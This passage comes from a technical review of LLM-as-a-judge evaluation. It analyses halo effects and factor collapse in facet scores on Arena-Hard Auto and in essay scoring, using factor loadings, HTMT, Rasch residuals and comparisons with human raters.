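|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
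| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |

The three factors together explain 64% of the variance, the average of the last column. They explain 93% of the variance in correctness, completeness and style, but little of the variance in the other two facets.

Loadings also give the approximate correlation between any two facets. Multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products:

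$$r_{ij} \approx \lambda_{i1}\lambda_{j1}+\lambda_{i2}\lambda_{j2}+\lambda_{i3}\lambda_{j3}$$

For completeness and style, this correlation is $0.84 \times 0.81 + 0.36 \times 0.33 + 0.31 \times 0.33 = 0.90$. Correctness correlates at about 0.85 with completeness and 0.81 with style. GPT-4o therefore rated these three facets very similarly even within single comparisons, though less similarly than in the originality experiment (0.99).

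Conciseness correlates at about −0.28 with completeness and −0.29 with style, which makes sense because a more complete answer is usually longer. Safety correlates at only 0.14 to 0.18 with the three similar facets. Most chatbots had nearly identical safety scores, probably because few of these technical questions raise any safety issue. With nearly every safety comparison a tie, there is little variation to correlate with other facets, so the low correlations don't mean the judge assessed safety well.

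### Correlations above 0.93

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used a similar prompt with four judges: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which is distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They tested different sets of chatbots and, for the two open-weight judges, compared results with and without reasoning.

In their first setting, Feuer and colleagues averaged the Spearman rank correlations between facets over the four judges and found values above 0.93 for most pairs. (Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the scores.) They call this factor collapse and conclude that the facets behave interchangeably. Conciseness was the clear exception in the 2024 data and probably accounts for many of the lower correlations here too.

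Feuer and colleagues don't say, in the main text or the appendix, whether they calculated the correlations over chatbots or over single judgments, and the correlations mean different things in each case. They do report in the main text that most of the analysis used raw judge scores and that the high correlations were present before any conversion to ratings, but they could still have averaged the raw scores for each chatbot before calculating the correlations.

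The 2024 factor analysis makes it unlikely that the correlations above 0.93 were computed over single judgments. Seven of the ten pairs of facets include safety or conciseness, which barely followed the other facets in GPT-4o's single judgments, and none of the ten correlations reached 0.93. Such a high correlation would be especially unlikely for safety with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because 33% of its judgments had no usable safety verdict and the researchers recorded those as ties. Correlations above 0.93 are much easier to get over chatbots, because averaging removes most of the noise.

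If so, the result is less alarming than it sounds. The first setting compared 11 chatbots, from OPT-125M to a version of GPT-4. These differ so much in ability that even a judge that rated each facet on its own merits would give highly correlated scores. Two facet rankings can also differ on similar chatbots and still have a high rank correlation. If the rankings of the 11 chatbots on two facets were identical except that five pairs of neighbours swapped places, the correlation would still be 0.95.

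### Alpha, HTMT and the cross-loading ratio

Feuer and colleagues also use three statistics from psychological testing, where many people each answer many questions. On a benchmark, chatbots take the place of the people. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page displays the benchmark's overall scores as a grid with 72 chatbots as rows and 500 questions as columns. Each of the five facets has its own such grid.

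**Cronbach's alpha** measures whether the columns of one grid rank the chatbots consistently. (It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.) For $n$ questions with scores $X_1$ to $X_n$,

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(X_j)}{\text{Var}\left(\sum_j X_j\right)}\right)$$

Suppose three chatbots score 1, 3 and 5 for correctness on one question and 2, 3 and 4 on another. The variances are 4 and 1, which sum to 5. The totals are 3, 6 and 9, with a variance of 9, so alpha is $2 \times (1 - 5/9) = 0.89$.

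Most facets in the study had an alpha of at least 0.9, which is easy to reach with 500 questions. If $n$ questions have equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, alpha is $n\bar\rho/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$. For $n = 500$, this reaches 0.90 when $\bar\rho$ is only 0.018.

Zhu mentions this use of alpha while arguing more broadly that such coefficients should not be treated as properties of the judge. KR-20 is the version of alpha for yes-or-no verdicts, and in Zhu's data it was almost the same for the correct verdicts (0.523) as for Claude Haiku 4.5's. By this measure, a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable than one that made errors. Comparing judges on the same benchmark, as Feuer and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem, though clustered errors can still raise alpha.

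**The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT)** compares correlations between facets with correlations within them:

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|r|}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\overline{|r|}_{ii}\;\overline{|r|}_{jj}}}$$

The numerator of HTMT is the average absolute correlation between question scores on one facet and question scores on the other. The denominator uses the average correlations between different questions on the same facet. For example, if scores on different questions correlate at 0.40 on average within both correctness and style, and correctness scores correlate with style scores at 0.36, HTMT is $0.36/0.40 = 0.90$. The correlation of 0.36 is almost as high as the correlations within each facet allow, even though it looks low.

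The usual limit for distinct facets is 0.85, or 0.90 on a more lenient standard. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applies both limits to a five-facet questionnaire. Nine of the ten pairs of facets were below 0.85, and the other was at 0.89.

That questionnaire had 375 complete responses, while each of Feuer and colleagues' settings had only 10 to 12 chatbots. The small sample matters because HTMT ignores the sign of each correlation, so chance correlations don't cancel out. Two unrelated columns have an average absolute correlation of about 0.04 with 375 rows and about 0.26 with 11. With 11 rows, two unrelated facets would therefore have an HTMT of about 0.65 if the average correlation within each facet were 0.40, and close to 1 if the scores were pure noise.

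HTMT also depends little on how a judge treats a single answer. Only one in 500 of the correlations in its numerator pairs correctness and style on the same question. The rest pair correctness on one question with style on another. A high HTMT therefore means that chatbots that do well on correctness tend to do well on style, whether or not the judge distinguishes the two in a particular answer.

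**The cross-loading ratio (CLR)** divides a facet's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other:

$$\text{CLR}_i = \frac{\lambda_{ii}}{\max_{j\neq i}|\lambda_{ij}|}$$

The appendix treats a ratio of 1 or less as no separation and 2 or more as strong separation. These thresholds work only if each facet has its own factor. In GPT-4o's 2024 judgments, completeness and style both loaded mainly on the quality factor. If quality is treated as the own factor for both, their ratios are about 2.3 and 2.4, which would count as strong separation even though the two facets correlate at 0.90. Using accuracy as style's own factor instead gives style a ratio of 0.4.

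Feuer and colleagues found large cross-loadings for most judges and combined all three statistics into one index of psychometric validity. The separate statistics are easier to interpret than the index, because the main text and the appendix give different formulas for it.

### Verdicts that the facets don't explain

The rank correlations suggest that the facets carry much the same information. If the judge also based its overall verdict on them, the facets should predict that verdict well. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a measure they call schematic adherence, a regression of the overall verdict $o$ on the five facet scores $f_1$ to $f_5$:

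$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the facets, in case the judge combined them nonlinearly. Adherence is the higher of the two fits' $R^2$ values, the share of variance in the overall verdict that the facets explain. Unlike the rank correlations, these figures clearly come from single judgments.

The last column below follows from the simpler regression. The five facets together explain at least as much of the variation in the overall verdict as any one of them alone, so no facet can correlate with the verdict more strongly than the square root of $R^2$.

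| Judge | Variance unexplained | Highest possible correlation of any facet with the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% | 0.32 |

None of these judges came near the 0.99 found in the originality experiment. Their facet scores for single answers were not near-copies of the overall verdict, whatever caused the high correlations between facets.

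Part of the apparent contradiction is that the two findings probably come from different levels, with the facet correlations calculated over chatbots and $R^2$ over single judgments. But the findings would be compatible even at the same level, because similarity among facets and their link to the overall score are separate properties. If five facets all correlate with one another at $\rho$ and with the overall score at $r$, then

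$$R^2 = \frac{5r^2}{1+4\rho}$$

Either property can be high or low without the other:

| Correlation among the facets | Correlation of each facet with the overall score | Variance in the overall score explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.95 | 96% |
| 0.93 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.44 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.14 | 10% |

In the second row, the judge gives an answer nearly the same score on every facet, but its verdict depends little on those scores. In the third row, the overall score is close to a plain average of five unrelated facets.

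Some variance can go unexplained even when the judge weighs the facets as instructed. Under the 2025 prompt, the judge had to consider how much each facet mattered for each task, so its weights should have changed from question to question. Suppose a judge bases its overall score on correctness alone for half of the questions and on style alone for the other half. If the two facets are uncorrelated, a regression with fixed weights explains only 50% of the variance, even though the facet scores fully determine the overall score on every question.

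This explanation gets weaker as the facets become more alike, because changing the weights of near-identical scores hardly changes the result. If the two facets correlate at 0.85, the same regression explains about 93% of the variance. Changing weights therefore can't account for DeepSeek-R1-32B's 90% if its main facets were as similar as GPT-4o's.

Unreadable answers can't explain the low $R^2$ either. When the researchers' software couldn't find a facet verdict, it recorded a tie, which happened in 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments without reasoning. If such failures were random and affected only the facets, they would lower an $R^2$ of 0.70 to about 0.55 or 0.60, far above the 0.10 to 0.13 that the researchers found. Most of the gap seems to arise because the judge's overall verdicts had little to do with the facet scores it had just written.

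In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) reuse schematic adherence as a measure of bias, with the same benchmark and judges. They define it as $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, which on the 2025 figures would be 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and up to 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Their method shrinks the judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size is unlikely to change the results by more than a set amount. Across the biases and judges they tested, the adjusted scores had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

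Some of the unexplained variance may reflect the task-specific weighting requested in the prompt, so not all of it should be counted as bias. The measure can also miss homogenisation entirely, because a judge that copied its overall verdict into every facet would have an $R^2$ of 1 and a measured bias of zero.

### What the conversion to Elo ratings hides

Arena-Hard Auto reports neither facet scores nor single verdicts. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, best known from chess, a chatbot rated $D$ points above the baseline should win with probability

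$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

The benchmark first turns verdicts into wins. A chatbot gets three wins if the judge strongly prefers its answer and one if the preference is only slight, while a tie gives each side half a win.

Suppose a chatbot is judged in ten comparisons, one per question, and every preference is slight. It wins questions 1 to 6 on correctness and questions 5 to 10 on style. The two facets disagree on eight of the ten questions, but each gives the chatbot a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 Elo points. If it also wins any six questions overall, its overall rating will be the same. The ratings therefore do not show how often the facets disagree or how closely the overall verdict follows them.

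After the conversion, Feuer and colleagues' linear regression had an $R^2$ of 0.998, and the version with squares and products had 1.000. They attribute the close fit to the rating method, partly because it imposes a consistent order on preferences that may be circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That can't be the main reason here, because each chatbot is compared only with the baseline, so the benchmark contains no such circles. Each rating is the chatbot's weighted win rate on a different scale.

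Averaging explains most of the correlation between facet and overall scores across chatbots. Suppose 15% of the variance in the judge's scores is between chatbots, where a facet and the overall score correlate perfectly, and the other 85% is within chatbots, where they correlate at 0.20. Across single judgments, the correlation is 0.32, so the facet explains 10% of the variance in the overall score. Averaging 1,000 judgments per chatbot raises the correlation above 0.99, even without converting the scores to Elo ratings.

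The small number of chatbots also inflates the fit. With 11 data points, five columns of random numbers would explain half the variance on average. The version with squares and products has 20 terms, enough to fit any 11 ratings perfectly, so the $R^2$ of 1.000 was guaranteed if the regression used one point per chatbot.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that a stable average can hide many changed verdicts on the newer Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the same 500 questions, judging each a win for one chatbot or a tie. Rerunning the same setup at temperature 0 moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100, but changed the verdict on 21.2% of questions. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved towards one chatbot and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

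Yorke also replaced the default criteria with ones that put accuracy first. The score fell by only half a point, but 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than expected from repeat runs of the two setups. A judge can therefore apply a different standard to many answers without visibly changing the ranking.

### Does joint scoring cause the similarity?

Feuer and colleagues' judges gave all six verdicts in one answer, so the facet scores could have influenced one another. To check, the researchers also ran the benchmark with only one facet in the prompt, testing correctness, conciseness and style with the first set of chatbots and two different baselines. The Elo scores changed a lot, but the chatbots stayed in largely the same order. Feuer and colleagues conclude that joint scoring didn't cause the problems they found.

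This inference is reasonable for rankings of chatbots. If the correctness and style rankings were nearly identical under joint scoring, and each kept largely the same order when scored alone, then the separately scored rankings must also resemble each other. Something other than joint scoring makes them similar, and an obvious candidate is the real difference in ability between OPT-125M and GPT-4. The test doesn't cover completeness or safety.

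The test shows very little about single answers. Joint scoring could make the correctness and style verdicts on each answer much more alike without changing which chatbot has the higher average. Yorke's results show how insensitive such averages are. Xiong and colleagues found a large effect because they examined single comparisons, in which joint scoring made GPT-4o much less likely to pick different winners on different facets.

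Rao and Callison-Burch cite Feuer and colleagues among the studies that support judging each criterion separately, but the isolation test doesn't provide that support. Feuer and colleagues concluded from it that joint scoring wasn't to blame, and the test didn't measure whether separate calls made the facets more distinct.

Arena-Hard Auto lacks human verdicts on each facet, but having them wouldn't settle that question either. A judge's scores for one facet can match human scores for that facet best and still depend on other facets, as *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) points out. A more direct test would compare how strongly the correctness and style verdicts on individual answers correlate under joint and separate scoring. Feuer and colleagues collected the judgments needed for this test but reported only the Elo scores and rankings.

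## Essay scores compared with those of trained human raters

Unlike Arena-Hard Auto, some collections of student essays include human scores for each facet. Sunkavalli used two of these collections to test whether LLM evaluators show more halo than people. The comparison planned before data collection suggested that they do. A follow-up on the same essays and facets suggested the opposite, and neither result is conclusive.

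### The essays and the raters

The main collection contains 977 practice essays in Portuguese for the ENEM, a Brazilian school exam. Graders at essay-correction websites had scored each essay on the exam's five official competencies, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every essay three times. They gave all five scores in one answer, which was limited to 100 tokens and so left no room to reason in writing first.

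The second collection, ASAP, contains English essays that two trained raters scored independently. In sets 7 and 8, the raters also scored separate traits, so these sets can serve as a human baseline for halo. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so only eleven models scored the ASAP essays.

The audit is useful here for its comparison with human raters. It can't show whether scored examples increase halo, because it didn't compare prompts with and without them.

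### Correlating what a Rasch model leaves over

On the Brazilian essays, the average raw correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the twelve evaluators. It was 0.64 for the human scores, near the middle of that range. If five competencies correlate with one another at 0.79, each correlates with their total at about 0.91, so even the evaluator with the highest average was well below the 0.99 in the originality experiment.

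Sunkavalli tried to remove the part of these correlations that reflects real differences in ability, using a many-facet Rasch model. (In this name, "facet" means any influence on a score, including the essay and the rater.) The method has four steps:

1. Estimate a quality for each essay, a severity for each rater and a difficulty for each competency.
2. Use these three estimates to calculate the score the rater should give.
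3. Subtract that expected score from the actual one, and divide by the spread the model expects. The result is a standardised residual.
4. For each rater, correlate the residuals for every pair of competencies across all the essays, then average the correlations.

The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one score category over the one below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

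Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of rater $j$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of competency $d$, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching category $k$. Sunkavalli's version adds a term for the repeat runs. If quality is 1.5, severity 0.5, difficulty 0.2 and the threshold 0.1, the right side equals 0.7, and the higher category is about twice as likely as the lower one.

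Suppose one evaluator scores four essays on grammar and argument. The expected scores already allow for the evaluator's severity and for argument being harder than grammar.

| Essay | Grammar, expected | Grammar, given | Residual | Argument, expected | Argument, given | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 160 | +30 | 110 | 120 | +10 |
| B | 150 | 120 | −30 | 130 | 120 | −10 |
| C | 90 | 80 | −10 | 70 | 80 | +10 |
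| D | 110 | 120 | +10 | 90 | 80 | −10 |

The scores given correlate at 0.71 and the residuals at 0.45. The residuals are not divided by their expected spread, which would be similar for every score. Part of the raw correlation came from differences in quality between the essays, and the rest came from the evaluator scoring essay A too generously and essay B too harshly on both competencies.

However, a residual correlation can partly reflect real differences in quality. If essay A really is better than its estimated quality on both competencies, even a rater with no halo effect will have higher residuals on both. The method can also miss halo that all the raters share. If every model raises all five scores for an essay because it uses long words, the Rasch model will mostly treat the essay as better. Low residual correlations therefore don't show that facet scores are distinct, since all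 twelve evaluators could copy the same overall score into every facet and leave only small residuals.

Rasch measurement normally requires the data to fit the model, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains, but Sunkavalli's data fit poorly. Infit, a statistic that compares the size of the residuals with the size the model predicts, should be close to 1 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Sunkavalli reads this as a sign that the scores depended strongly on one another, and treats the model as a description of the data rather than a true measuring scale.

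### The planned comparison

The twelve evaluators had an average residual correlation of 0.264. The Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, from 0.15 to 0.22, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49. Newer versions were not consistently better. The correlation fell from 0.38 in Llama 3.3 to 0.16 in Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 in Nova Lite to 0.49 in Nova 2 Lite.

Evaluators that agreed better with the human scores did not show more halo. Across the twelve, the correlation between accuracy and residual halo was about −0.4. Twelve models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not support the idea that facet scores become less distinct as accuracy improves, as seemed to happen in the originality experiment.

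Under the original plan, the models had excess halo if their residual correlation was more than 0.10 above the human baseline. Sunkavalli took that baseline from the trained ASAP raters, whose average was 0.148. The models' average was 0.016 above the resulting threshold of 0.248.

This narrow pass depended on averaging two very different groups of human ratings. The raters in set 7 had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.07, while those in set 8 had 0.26, almost the same as the models' average. The plan also didn't specify whether the models had to pass on average or individually, and only five of the twelve passed individually. The comparison was between Portuguese exam competencies and English essay traits, so the facets themselves may have differed in how closely they were related.

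The Brazilian essays have their own human scores, with a residual correlation of 0.48. Only Nova 2 Lite exceeded that, but the human scores are a poor baseline because the collection doesn't identify the graders. If a lenient grader marked one essay and a strict one marked another, all five scores would tend to be high for the first essay and low for the second. Without the graders' identities, the model can't remove that difference in severity, so it looks like halo.

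### The same essays and traits

Sunkavalli then had the eleven available models score the traits in ASAP sets 7 and 8, which took another 7,700 calls. One Rasch model for each set covered both the models and the two human raters. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Essays | Raters included in the Rasch model | Residual correlations, models | Residual correlations, people |
|---|---|---|---|
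| Brazilian exam | Models and pooled human scores | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ASAP set 7 | People only | – | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| ASAP set 8 | People only | – | 0.26 |
| ASAP set 7 | Models and people | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | Models and people | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On set 7, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the less halo-prone human rater. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two raters, and the other nine models were below both.

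Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained raters, and calls the question unresolved. The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan and came after a reviewer objected to comparing different essays. Sunkavalli admits that the same check might not have been done if the original hypothesis had clearly failed.

### Why the human figures moved

The human trait scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. The analyses differed only in which other raters the Rasch model included.

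Some of the rise follows from simple arithmetic. With only two raters, each one's general impression of an essay makes up half of the average impression, so the quality estimate absorbs much of the halo. With thirteen raters it absorbs far less. In a simplified model, let each score be the essay's quality plus the rater's general impression (variance $h$) plus noise specific to that trait (variance $e$). If quality is estimated as the average of all scores from $J$ independent raters on $D$ traits, the residuals correlate at

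$$r = \frac{h\left(1-\frac{1}{J}\right)-\frac{e}{JD}}{h\left(1-\frac{1}{J}\right)+e\left(1-\frac{1}{JD}\right)}$$

If the two variances are equal and there are four traits, this gives 0.27 for two raters and 0.47 for thirteen, even though the amount of halo is the same in both cases.

This doesn't seem to be enough to explain set 7. By the same formula, a residual correlation of 0.07 with two raters would rise to about 0.26 with thirteen, but the human figures rose to 0.36 and 0.47. Another likely reason is that eleven of the thirteen raters were models, so the estimated quality of each essay mostly reflected the models' scores. If both people recognised a good essay that the models underrated, their scores would be higher than expected on every trait, and the analysis would count their better judgement as halo.

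The joint analysis therefore probably favours the models, while the analysis of people alone understates human halo. The follow-up removes the mismatch between essays but introduces an imbalance between raters. A fairer version would use equal numbers of people and models, or estimate quality from a separate panel.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead fits separate Rasch models to human and LLM ratings of summaries. In a study of halo, this would keep the LLMs' ratings from affecting the quality estimates used to assess the human raters, but each group would then be compared with its own consensus. Any impression that all the LLMs shared would become part of the texts' estimated quality and would not appear in the residuals.

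### Scoring each competency in a separate call

Sunkavalli also tested whether separate scoring reduces halo. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each competency, making 3,750 calls in all. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved.

This is more direct evidence than the isolation test on Arena-Hard Auto, which used chatbot rankings instead of correlations within single texts. It suggests that joint scoring caused about half of the residual correlation in these models. The rest may come from a general impression that the LLM forms in each call, or from links between the competencies that the Rasch model did not remove.

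The test was exploratory, and a fall in residual correlation doesn't necessarily mean the facet scores improved. If the models scored less consistently in separate calls, the extra noise alone would lower the correlation.

Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) looked at accuracy instead in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. The researchers asked for scores on nine criteria all at once, one after another in a conversation, or in nine separate prompts. Scores from separate prompts tended to agree best with human scores, but the advantage was small and all three methods gave similar scores.

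### Second-language essays and an overall score

In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) examined halo in the scoring of second-language writing. They used 140 essays, almost all by Asian learners of English, on whether college students should have part-time jobs. Eighty people had rated every essay, first for overall quality and then on ten facets, including complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate.

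The raters disagreed widely, so the researchers kept only the 12 whose ratings fitted a Rasch model acceptably on every scale. They combined these ratings into reference scores, adjusting for how severely each rater marked. In these scores, overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.993 with complexity, 0.982 with logicality and 0.976 with willingness to communicate.

Human scores can therefore be as homogenised as the most extreme model scores, at least when twelve people's ratings are combined. Combining ratings removes much of the random error that lowers correlations between one person's scores. GPT-4o-mini's scores in the originality experiment reached a correlation of 0.99 without being combined, so the two figures don't show that a single human rater homogenises facets as much as the model did.

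GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored the essays without examples. Each facet had its own prompt, which told the model to consider only that facet. The researchers also asked for an overall score and checked how well it predicted the human facet scores. The table gives rank correlations with the reference scores for each facet. The human figures come from a simulated exam in which one randomly chosen rater marks each essay.

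| Rater | Score requested | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Facet | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4.1 | Overall | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Facet | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Overall | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 | Facet | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 | Overall | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.724 |
| One person | Facet | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.696 |
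| One person | Overall | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.750 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted all three human facet scores better than its own facet scores did. The same was true of a single human rater. For Qwen and Llama, this held only for willingness to communicate. Bannò and colleagues suggest that halo and real links between the facets could both be responsible. Whatever the cause, good agreement with human facet scores does not prove that a model judged the facets separately.

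The low correlation for willingness to communicate also shows that GPT-4.1 did not simply repeat its overall score. Its overall score correlates with the human willingness scores at 0.910, while its willingness score correlates with them at only 0.340. By the same kind of bound used for the originality ratings, the correlation between GPT-4.1's two scores is at most 0.70, which is too low for them to be near-copies.

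GPT-4.1 was not clearly wrong to separate willingness to communicate from overall quality. Under the definition in its prompt, someone with limited English may be very willing to communicate, and someone with excellent English may not be. The suggested signs of willingness are how much the person wrote, how many ideas they offered and whether they used words such as "definitely". Yet the human scores for willingness ranked the essays almost exactly as overall quality did. Some of the disagreement between GPT-4.1 and the human raters may therefore come from a halo effect in the human scores, although these raters also agreed less with one another about willingness than about complexity or logicality.

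### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

Bannò and colleagues proposed a test that an overall score can't pass. They standardised the scores for each facet so that all ten had the same mean and spread, then compared each facet with the average of the essay's ten standardised scores. For facet $i$, the gap is

$$\Delta_i = \mu - z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the standardised score and $\mu$ the essay's average. A facet counts as a weakness if the gap is at least one standard deviation of such gaps across the essays, and as a strength if it is that far in the other direction. Suppose an essay averages 0.50 and scores 0.10 for logicality. The gap is 0.40, and if gaps for logicality have a standard deviation of 0.25, logicality is a weakness even though the essay is above the class average for it. A model that gave every facet the same standardised score would have no gaps, and so could not identify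 any weaknesses.

The researchers scored the results with $F_{0.5}$, which combines the share of facet flags that were correct with the share of true cases found, and gives more weight to the first. Flagging every facet would score about 12 out of 100.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | 33.7 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 37.2 | 46.5 |
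| Strengths | 32.0 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 47.8 |

On average, the models did about as well as one human rater, which suggests that their facet scores contained some separate information. The best result was for complexity as a strength. GPT-4.1 found 8 of the 22 essays that had this strength and flagged no others. It did much worse with fluency, scoring 22.5 for weaknesses and 19.4 for strengths.

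All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each facet using the same essays. The human figures are inflated further because the raters being tested also contributed to the reference scores. Two or three of them make up a sixth or a quarter of the panel that set those scores.

The strengths and weaknesses are also quite small. When two standardised scores correlate at 0.98, they typically differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Individual ratings are too noisy to detect such differences reliably, which helps explain why neither people nor models did well.

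### Other human baselines

Human scores for different essay traits aren't always as similar as in Bannò and colleagues' data. *ICLE++* (2026) reports human scores for ten traits of persuasive essays. The traits' correlations with overall quality ranged from 0.497 for thesis clarity to 0.718 for the persuasiveness of the argument, and most traits correlated only weakly with one another. Sentence structure, vocabulary and technical quality were more closely related, as one would expect of three language skills.

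The two collections differ in their essays, traits and scoring procedures, so the gap can't be attributed to better raters. Because of this gap, a model with facet correlations of 0.80 could look normal compared with one human dataset and badly homogenised compared with another.

In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), 37 teachers and five models scored 20 stories by German pupils on ten criteria, ending with an overall judgement. The models gave all ten scores in one answer, without examples. Correlations between criteria were at least 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for GPT-4o, higher than for the teachers. The correlations for o1-preview were lower, and the researchers thought they were more like the teachers'. This model also agreed best with the teachers' overall judgements, at 0.74, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-3.5.

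The researchers think GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o relied on their earlier scores more than on the text. That is plausible when a model gives all its scores together, but they didn't try a separate call for each score. Each model's scores were also averaged over ten runs, and averaging raises correlations. Only about five teachers rated each story, and different stories had different teachers. With 20 stories, even a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.90.

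Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B gave the same story scores that hardly agreed from one run to the next, with reliability coefficients of −0.04 and 0.01. Their weak correlations between criteria are therefore not good evidence that they judged each criterion separately, because random scores would also be nearly uncorrelated. A check for homogenisation also needs a check of reliability.

### Adding human marks to the prompt

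None of these studies compares facet correlations with and without scored examples. The closest, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 bioscience essays on seven criteria. Some conditions supplied only the rubric, while others added human marks as context. One condition also included the human markers' written feedback.

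Supplying human marks brought the models' average marks closer to the human averages, but only modestly and inconsistently. In every condition, the models' marks were less spread out than the human marks. With the rubric alone, the standard deviation of the marks for each criterion was about 3 to 3.5 points below the human figure on average. The gap was 4 to 4.7 points when human marks were supplied, and more than 5 when a model marked the essays one after another in the same chat without human marks.

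The range of marks can narrow without the facets merging. Halving every mark's distance from the average would halve the spread of each criterion but leave the correlations between criteria unchanged. Kay and colleagues report averages and spreads but not those correlations, although their marks would be enough to calculate them for both models in all four conditions.

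## Why scored examples could pull facet scores together

The originality experiment seems to be the only published comparison of facet correlations with and without scored examples, and it didn't test why the examples pushed them up. Related studies make some explanations more likely than others, but the cause is still a matter of inference. There are five main candidates:

- a shared scale: the examples showed only what a 1, 3 or 5 for originality looks like, and the model reused that scale for every facet
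- copying: the model wrote the originality score first, and the facet scores followed it
- less noise: the examples steadied the scores and so uncovered correlations that random error had hidden
- aligned cut-offs: the examples changed where the model drew the lines between whole-number scores
- overlap: originality consists of its facets, so it has to correlate with them

If the examples pulled the scores together by reducing noise or aligning cut-offs, the model's judgements of the facets were already nearly identical before it saw any examples. Removing the examples would then make the scores look more distinct without making them more informative. If the cause was instead a shared scale or copying, the scores lost real differences between the facets, and a better prompt might recover them.

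### A shared scale

Laverghetta and colleagues' prompt defined each facet and gave it its own five labels, such as "very unclever" to "very clever" for cleverness. But the three example ideas had only originality scores, so a model rating cleverness had no example cleverness scores to compare against. If it matched the new idea most closely to the example with a 3, it could easily give a 3 for all four scores.

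No one has tested this explanation. If it is right, examples with a score for each facet should reduce homogenisation, and examples of clever but common ideas should reduce it further. People who saw the same examples separated remoteness from uncommonness better than people who saw none, so the examples don't lead every rater to use a shared scale. The comparison isn't exact, though, because people explained their originality score before they rated the facets, and the models didn't.

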